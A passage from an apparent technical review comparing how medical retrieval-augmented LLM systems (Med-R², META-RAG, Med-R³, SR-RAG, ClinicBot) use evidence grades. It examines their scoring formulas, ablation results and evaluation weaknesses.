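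| Weight | Moves passages with better grades up the ranking | The reason for the order, if the LLM receives the passages without their grades |
| Train | Rewards the LLM during training for finding documents with better grades | Any simple way to inspect or change the preference |
| Label | Keeps the grade beside the passage and shows it with the claim | Very little, provided the LLM attaches the grade to the right claim |

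Inaccurate grades lead to poor results in any design. Most of the systems below grade a document by its type, although a single guideline can contain both well-supported and poorly supported recommendations.

### Fixed weights in Med-R²

The simplest way to weight evidence is to give each grade a fixed number of points. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-R²*, use nine levels. An ordinary reranker first picks out the most relevant documents, which still contain more text than the LLM can take in. The software then scores each remaining document x:

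F(x) = h(x) × g(x) × (1 + α·u(x)), where h(x) = 9 − (e − 1)

Here e is the evidence level, from 1 for the most credible to 9 for the least, so h runs from 9 down to 1. The term g estimates how well the type of text suits the question. For example, a how-to question needs a text that describes the steps. The term u measures how much the document helps a small LLM answer, and α is the weight given to u.

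The nine levels are evenly spaced, but because the grade multiplies the rest of the score, some steps matter more than others. Moving from level 9 to level 8 doubles a document's score, while moving from level 2 to level 1 raises it by only an eighth. Lu and colleagues set this mapping by hand, and neither ratio has a basis in evidence-based medicine.

Med-R² also drops lower-graded documents when retrieved documents contradict each other. This reduces the contradictions in the LLM's input, but the doctor gets no sign that the evidence conflicts. For instance, a new case report of liver injury could be dropped because it contradicts an older trial that found the drug safe.

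Adding the whole reranking stage to ordinary RAG raised average accuracy on five medical question sets from 48.4% to 56.3% for an 8-billion-parameter LLM and from 70.6% to 75.1% for a 70-billion-parameter one. A 32-billion-parameter model gained only about one percentage point. These comparisons test all three terms together, so they don't show how much the evidence grade contributed.

### META-RAG: reliability, disagreement and fit

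A document's type doesn't show how well the researchers ran the study or whether its results apply to a particular patient. *META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses ideas from meta-analysis to try to assess both.

One retrieval system gives each article a reliability score. Publication type is worth 1 to 7 points, and recent articles get a bonus of up to one point. An LLM then answers questions about the study's methods, such as whether the data are complete, and its answers also count toward the score.

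The software next checks for heterogeneity, or disagreement between studies. It combines the question with each possible answer to form a claim, and an LLM labels each article as supporting, opposing or irrelevant to the claim. The software counts support as 1 and opposition as 0, then applies a standard formula to measure how much the studies differ. If removing an article would greatly reduce the disagreement, the software drops that article unless its reliability score is high.

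This works much like a majority vote. If eight articles support a claim and two oppose it, removing one of the two cuts the measured disagreement by more than a third, while removing one of the eight increases it. A real meta-analysis gives more weight to larger studies, but most of the articles don't report the figures needed for that. META-RAG therefore treats them all as equally precise, and the report on forty women who took corvadine would count as much as a cohort study of forty thousand. This makes the exemption for reliable articles essential, because without it the filter could have dropped the CAST trial for contradicting many earlier papers in favour of encainide.

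Finally, an LLM scores applicability, which Sun and colleagues call extrapolation. This is how closely the people, treatment and outcomes in the article match the user's case. The ranking score combines it with reliability:

S = r² × T

Here r is reliability and T is applicability. Squaring r gives it a lot of influence. To illustrate with invented numbers, an article with r = 6 that only half fits the patient (T = 0.5) scores 18. It ranks ahead of an article with r = 4 that fits perfectly (T = 1) and scores 16.

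Sun and colleagues report that META-RAG improves accuracy by up to 11.4 percentage points. The largest gain was for Llama 3.0 8B, a small LLM, which answered 44.0% of a set of exam questions correctly with META-RAG and 32.6% with articles picked at random from the same search results. The LLM scored 38.7% with no documents, so the random articles lowered its accuracy, and META-RAG's gain over using no documents was 5.3 points. The 44.0% is also the best of four results, for one to four articles. With two articles, the score was 38.0%.

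On a larger set of 5,000 questions, models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters scored between two and three points higher with META-RAG than without documents. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with META-RAG (30.8%) than without documents (35.1%).

The team also removed one step at a time and tested Llama again.

| Version of META-RAG | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 44.0% |
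| Without reliability | 40.0% |
| Without the check for disagreement | 38.7% |
| Without applicability | 34.7% |

Applicability made the largest difference, which fits GRADE's practice of lowering certainty for indirect evidence. The test had at most 300 questions, so the ranking of the other two steps could easily be due to chance.

### Med-R³: rewarding good evidence during training

Some of the researchers behind Med-R² have also tried to train the LLM itself to favour better evidence. *Med-R³* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

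The model practises reasoning, then searching, then both together. In the search stage, it earns points for correct answers, for following the required format, for using retrieved facts in its reasoning, and for the quality of the D documents it retrieved:

R = (1/D) Σⱼ (6 − (eⱼ − 1))

DeepSeek-V3 assigns each document an evidence level from 1 (best) to 6 (weakest). Each document gets 7 points minus its level, and the points are averaged across the documents that the model's search returns. Three documents at levels 1, 3 and 6 get 6, 4 and 1 points, for an average of 3.67. Without the level 6 document, the average would be 5. The formula therefore rewards searches that leave out weak evidence, even when the weak document is the only one about side effects. The last stage of training limits this risk by scoring only format and correctness.

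Med-R³ provides one of the few direct tests of whether attention to evidence quality makes answers more accurate. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, had an average accuracy of 56.0% when trained with the quality reward and 54.2% without it. Removing the reward for using retrieved facts lowered accuracy slightly more, by 2.3 points.

The gain from the quality reward is small. DeepSeek-V3 graded the documents, scored the training attempts and judged the test answers, so its mistakes could affect both sides of the comparison. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on such a model may spread its biases.

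The preference is also hard to change, because lowering the level given to expert consensus would require training Med-R³ again. With fixed weights, a builder could do this by changing one number. A builder also couldn't determine Med-R³'s current preference by inspecting the trained model.

### SR-RAG: learning the weights

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph*, criticize systems such as Med-R² and META-RAG for using formulas that their designers set by hand. Their system, SR-RAG, answers questions about sports rehabilitation and learns from examples how much weight to give each grade. People assigned the grades after reading each document's abstract.

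| Grade | Documents | Learned adjustment, u |
|---|---|---|
| A | Guidelines and expert consensus | 0 |
| B | Systematic reviews and meta-analyses | −0.1287 |
| C | Randomised controlled trials | −0.2575 |
| D | Cohort studies | −0.3863 |
| E | Other research | −0.5151 |

The ranking score of a passage is:

r = a·s + u

Here s is the relevance score from an ordinary reranker, a is a learned scaling factor equal to 1.0348, and u is the adjustment for the passage's grade. Zhang and colleagues call u a grade bias, which is unrelated to risk of bias in a study.

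To learn these values, the researchers paired passages that supported the answer to a question with passages that didn't. The formula gives the probability that the supporting passage should rank higher:

P = σ(a·Δs + u₊ − u₋), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Δs is the supporting passage's relevance score minus the other passage's, and u₊ and u₋ are the adjustments for their grades. The software looked for the values of a and u that maximized these probabilities across 983 training questions. A penalty pulled the adjustments towards zero unless the examples justified them. The researchers also fixed the order of the grades in advance, so the adjustments could give a grade no effect but could not rank cohort studies above trials.

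One of the paper's questions is when a child with congenital heart disease should do high-intensity interval training instead of steady exercise. The search might find a guideline passage (grade A) with a relevance score of 2.0 and a trial passage (grade C) with a score of 2.2.

| Passage | Calculation | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | 1.0348 × 2.0 + 0 | 2.070 |
| Trial | 1.0348 × 2.2 − 0.2575 | 2.019 |

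The guideline now ranks above the trial, although the trial matched the question slightly better. If the trial's relevance score were 2.3, its total would be 2.123 and it would stay above the guideline. The grade changes the order only when the relevance scores are close, within about 0.25 for an A against a C and 0.5 for an A against an E. If the relevance score represents log-odds, as is usual for such rerankers, an extra half point raises a 50% chance of relevance to 62%.

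### What the grades added to SR-RAG

Zhang and colleagues tested the ranking on 327 new questions, looking at the top 12 passages for each.

| Ranking method | Average grade of supporting passages (higher is better) | Supporting passages with grade A or B | Pairs in which the supporting passage ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 3.18 | 36.2% | 52.3% |
| Evenly spaced weights, tuned by hand | 3.34 | 41.8% | 58.6% |
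| Learned weights | 3.51 | 47.3% | 64.1% |

The paper concludes that learning the weights works better than setting them by hand. But the steps between the learned weights are equal to three decimal places. Values learned separately would rarely be so even, so the training examples probably had little influence on their relative sizes. A hand-set penalty of 0.124 per grade would produce almost exactly the same ranking, so the improvement may only reflect a different choice of penalty in the hand-tuned version.

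The grade adjustment had a much smaller effect on the finished answers. The team tested this by removing the adjustment and rerunning the system with DeepSeek-V3 as the LLM.

| Measure | With the adjustment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting passages found in the top ten | 0.812 | 0.810 |
| Key facts covered by the answer | 0.830 | 0.822 |
| Faithfulness to the passages | 0.819 | 0.818 |
| Match to the clinical question | 0.788 | 0.768 |

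The adjustment barely changed which passages the system found, probably because it mostly reordered passages already near the top. The last row measures whether the answer concerns the right patients, treatment, comparison, outcome and period. The adjustment raised this score by 0.020, while organising the knowledge graph around those same details raised it by 0.087. So fit with the question mattered more than the grade, as it did in META-RAG. The 0.020 may also be an overestimate, because the reference answers put grade A evidence first.

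SR-RAG also outscored an adapted version of Med-R² on this measure, 0.788 to 0.678. Without the grade adjustment it scored 0.768, so most of its lead came from other parts of the system. Five rehabilitation experts gave 20 of its answers an average of 4.71 out of 5 for factual accuracy, but they didn't rate a version without grades.

The top grade is the weakest part of the scheme, because it groups guidelines with expert consensus and ranks both above systematic reviews. Zhang and colleagues note that research on exercise for children with congenital heart disease was still mostly observational in 2024, and that authoritative guidelines had only recently appeared. Under their scheme, a cohort study of these children gets a D, while a guideline based on the same study gets an A. The guideline adds the panel's judgement, which is useful, but it doesn't make the underlying evidence stronger.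 The stroke guidelines that recommended compression stockings would likewise have had an advantage over the trial that found the stockings useless.

SR-RAG doesn't assess bias within studies either, so a careless trial and a careful one both get a grade of C. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adding GRADE's finer judgements. Their knowledge graph already has fields for certainty of evidence and strength of recommendation, but the ranking formula doesn't use them.

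### A quality score that measures extraction

Software can also carry a quality score that has little to do with the strength of evidence. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, had three LLMs turn Chinese diabetes guidelines into a knowledge graph. Each link in the graph gets a score:

Q = 0.3 × S + 0.7 × E

S measures how well the link fits the graph's rules, such as which kinds of entity a relation can join. E depends on how many of the LLMs extracted the link (30%), how many passages contain it (20%) and whether a person has approved it (50%). Links that score at least 0.85 are "core", those from 0.70 up to 0.85 are "extended", and the rest are "exploratory".

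The system then uses the score, Q, to rank links and to guide the LLM's answer. Q makes up 40% of a link's ranking score, and relevance the other 60%. The prompt instructs the LLM to base its answer mainly on core links and not to present exploratory ones as definite. For doses, contraindications and side effects, exploratory links are for reference only.

On 301 questions, an LLM with no documents omitted required knowledge in 16.3% of its answers and conflicted with the guidelines or the graph in 16.3%. The full system reduced these rates to 5.3% and 2.7%. Retrieval without the quality score reduced omissions to 8.3%, and using the score in the ranking reduced them to 5.0%, or about ten fewer questions. Adding the instructions about tiers left omissions almost unchanged and reduced conflicts from 4.7% to 2.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

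The test also favoured the system. The researchers wrote the questions from links in the graph, so the graph always contained the knowledge needed to answer them. The same LLM, GLM-4-Plus, helped extract the links, wrote the answers and judged them. As an independent check, two diabetes specialists rated the answers to 100 questions without knowing which system had written them. They gave the full system 4.68 out of 5 and the LLM without documents 4.21, but they didn't rate answers from retrieval without the quality score.

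Q mainly measures whether a link faithfully reflects a guideline. Suppose the obstetricians' guideline says that research has shown no increase in malformations with corvadine, but that research is a report on forty women with no comparison group. If all three LLMs extract the claim from a single passage, it fits the graph's rules perfectly, and a reviewer approves it, then E is about 0.87 and Q about 0.91, so the link is core despite the weak research.

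Extraction is still worth checking, because it introduced the error that turned a treatment for one rare heart rhythm disorder into a treatment for any fast heartbeat. Experts checked 1,888 links from a newer diabetes guideline and found that 859 were wrong. In 57 of these, an LLM had turned advice for particular patients into a general rule. Such a link can satisfy all the graph's rules, so Hu and colleagues recommend explicitly recording the conditions under which the advice applies. A builder could store the guideline's own evidence grade in the same record as Q, under a different name.

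### Showing the grade

*ClinicBot* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) takes the most direct approach by showing the guideline panel's own grade. The chatbot answers from the American Diabetes Association's 2025 standards of care. It stores each recommendation with its number and grade, retrieves recommendations ahead of tables and background text, and cites them in the form "Rec 2.2a (B)". It doesn't need a new grade, and the doctor can look up the recommendation.

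The right grade can still appear beside a wrong claim, which would make the mistake more convincing. In the paper's demonstration, a patient has a fasting glucose of 130 mg/dL. The chatbot retrieves a grade A recommendation that defines prediabetes as 100 to 125, then tells the doctor that 130 indicates prediabetes, although 126 or more is in the range for diabetes. The chatbot checks that any threshold it quotes matches the source exactly, but not whether the patient's result falls within the range.

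Nananukul and Kejriwal report 96% accuracy on 30 questions, counting both the 19 fully correct answers and the 10 with minor omissions as accurate. They didn't test a version of the system without evidence grades.

Labels are also less useful when they combine different judgements. *Brain AI Scientist* (Zhao, Gu and Fang, 2026) describes a system that suggests treatments for psychiatric patients, with star ratings beside them. The system ranks studies by a composite score that includes their methods, their similarity to the patient and the journal's impact factor. A doctor can't tell from such a score whether a study is sound but covers different patients, or is weak but covers similar ones.

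In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 1,536 questions. Every scoring criterion that makes a medical claim links to a passage in a collection of about 40,000 documents. The researchers sort the sources into three tiers.

| Tier | Sources |
|---|---|
| A | Current evidence-based guidelines and regulators' safety documents |
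| B | Peer-reviewed consensus statements from professional groups |
| C | Current textbooks and institutions' validated procedures |

The researchers caution that this tiering "is not itself a validated grading system". They record the tier, the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation in separate fields, and they don't let software infer one from another. A guideline in tier A can therefore have a very low certainty rating, which SR-RAG's single letter can't show. Consensus statements also have their own tier.

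The benchmark shows that a model can have the right guideline and still do badly. Ten LLMs scored between 0.975 and 0.997 out of 1 on questions about what guidelines recommend, but only between 0.182 and 0.447 on interpreting real laboratory reports. On the reports, they averaged 0.770 for spotting the relevant findings and 0.165 for matching them to evidence. The evidence score is low partly because models lost marks for not naming a source, usually a Chinese guideline, even though they weren't asked for one. The researchers didn't test the general-purpose models with retrieval, so the benchmark can't yet show whether evidence grades would help.

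### What the evaluations can show

Many of these evaluations count a preference for high grades as success. In an extreme example, *Evaluating Factual Density in Multi-Source RAG* (2026) reports that a new ranking formula raised the share of passages from systematic reviews from 40% to 100% for a single question. The paper presents this as an improvement but acknowledges that one question can't establish a general effect. The result would look just as good if the reviews were out of date or covered the wrong patients. The average grade in SR-RAG's ranking test has the same weakness.

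Finding the right passage more often may improve answers only slightly. *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (2026) tested a reranker on patients' notes, without evidence grades. The share of questions with the right passage in the top ten rose from 46.6% to 60.6%, but the share answered correctly rose by only about four percentage points. The LLM wrongly answered 222 of the 606 questions for which the system had found the right passage.

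Of the systems described here, only META-RAG and Med-R³ have tests that isolate how evidence quality affects correct answers. Removing META-RAG's reliability step lowered the best score by 4.0 points, and removing Med-R³'s quality reward lowered the average by 1.8. Both results favour grading, but they come from small models. For comparison, in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the question raised a small model's accuracy from 64.4% to 71.1% on 45 cases.

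Most of the test questions also have settled answers, and weak and strong evidence usually agree on them. Grading should matter more when the two disagree, as they did over compression stockings for stroke patients. To test this, researchers could build a corpus from documents published before and after several medical reversals. They could then give one LLM the same search results with weak evidence removed, ranked lower, labelled or left unchanged, and count how often it recommends a practice that trials have refuted.

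### Choosing between filtering, weighting and labelling

Until someone runs such a test, designers have to choose mostly by considering what evidence each design can lose. Filtering suits documents that should be excluded whatever the question, such as retracted papers and guidelines that a newer version has replaced. It is a poor way to handle low-certainty evidence, which may be the only evidence available on harm in pregnancy.

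Weighting passages by evidence grade works best as a tie-breaker, with small adjustments like SR-RAG's. The results from META-RAG and SR-RAG suggest that a passage's fit with the patient and the question matters more than its grade. The order of the grades should also depend on the kind of question, as it does in the Oxford levels.

Labelling loses the least information, and builders can add it to either of the other designs. The label should give the panel's own grade, the grading scheme and the outcome the grade applies to. An LLM may drop or misquote the label when it writes the answer, so it is safer to have ordinary software copy the label from the stored record and print it next to the citation. For corvadine, the doctor would then see "conditional recommendation; very low certainty on birth defects (GRADE)" even if the LLM had written only that the society supports the drug.
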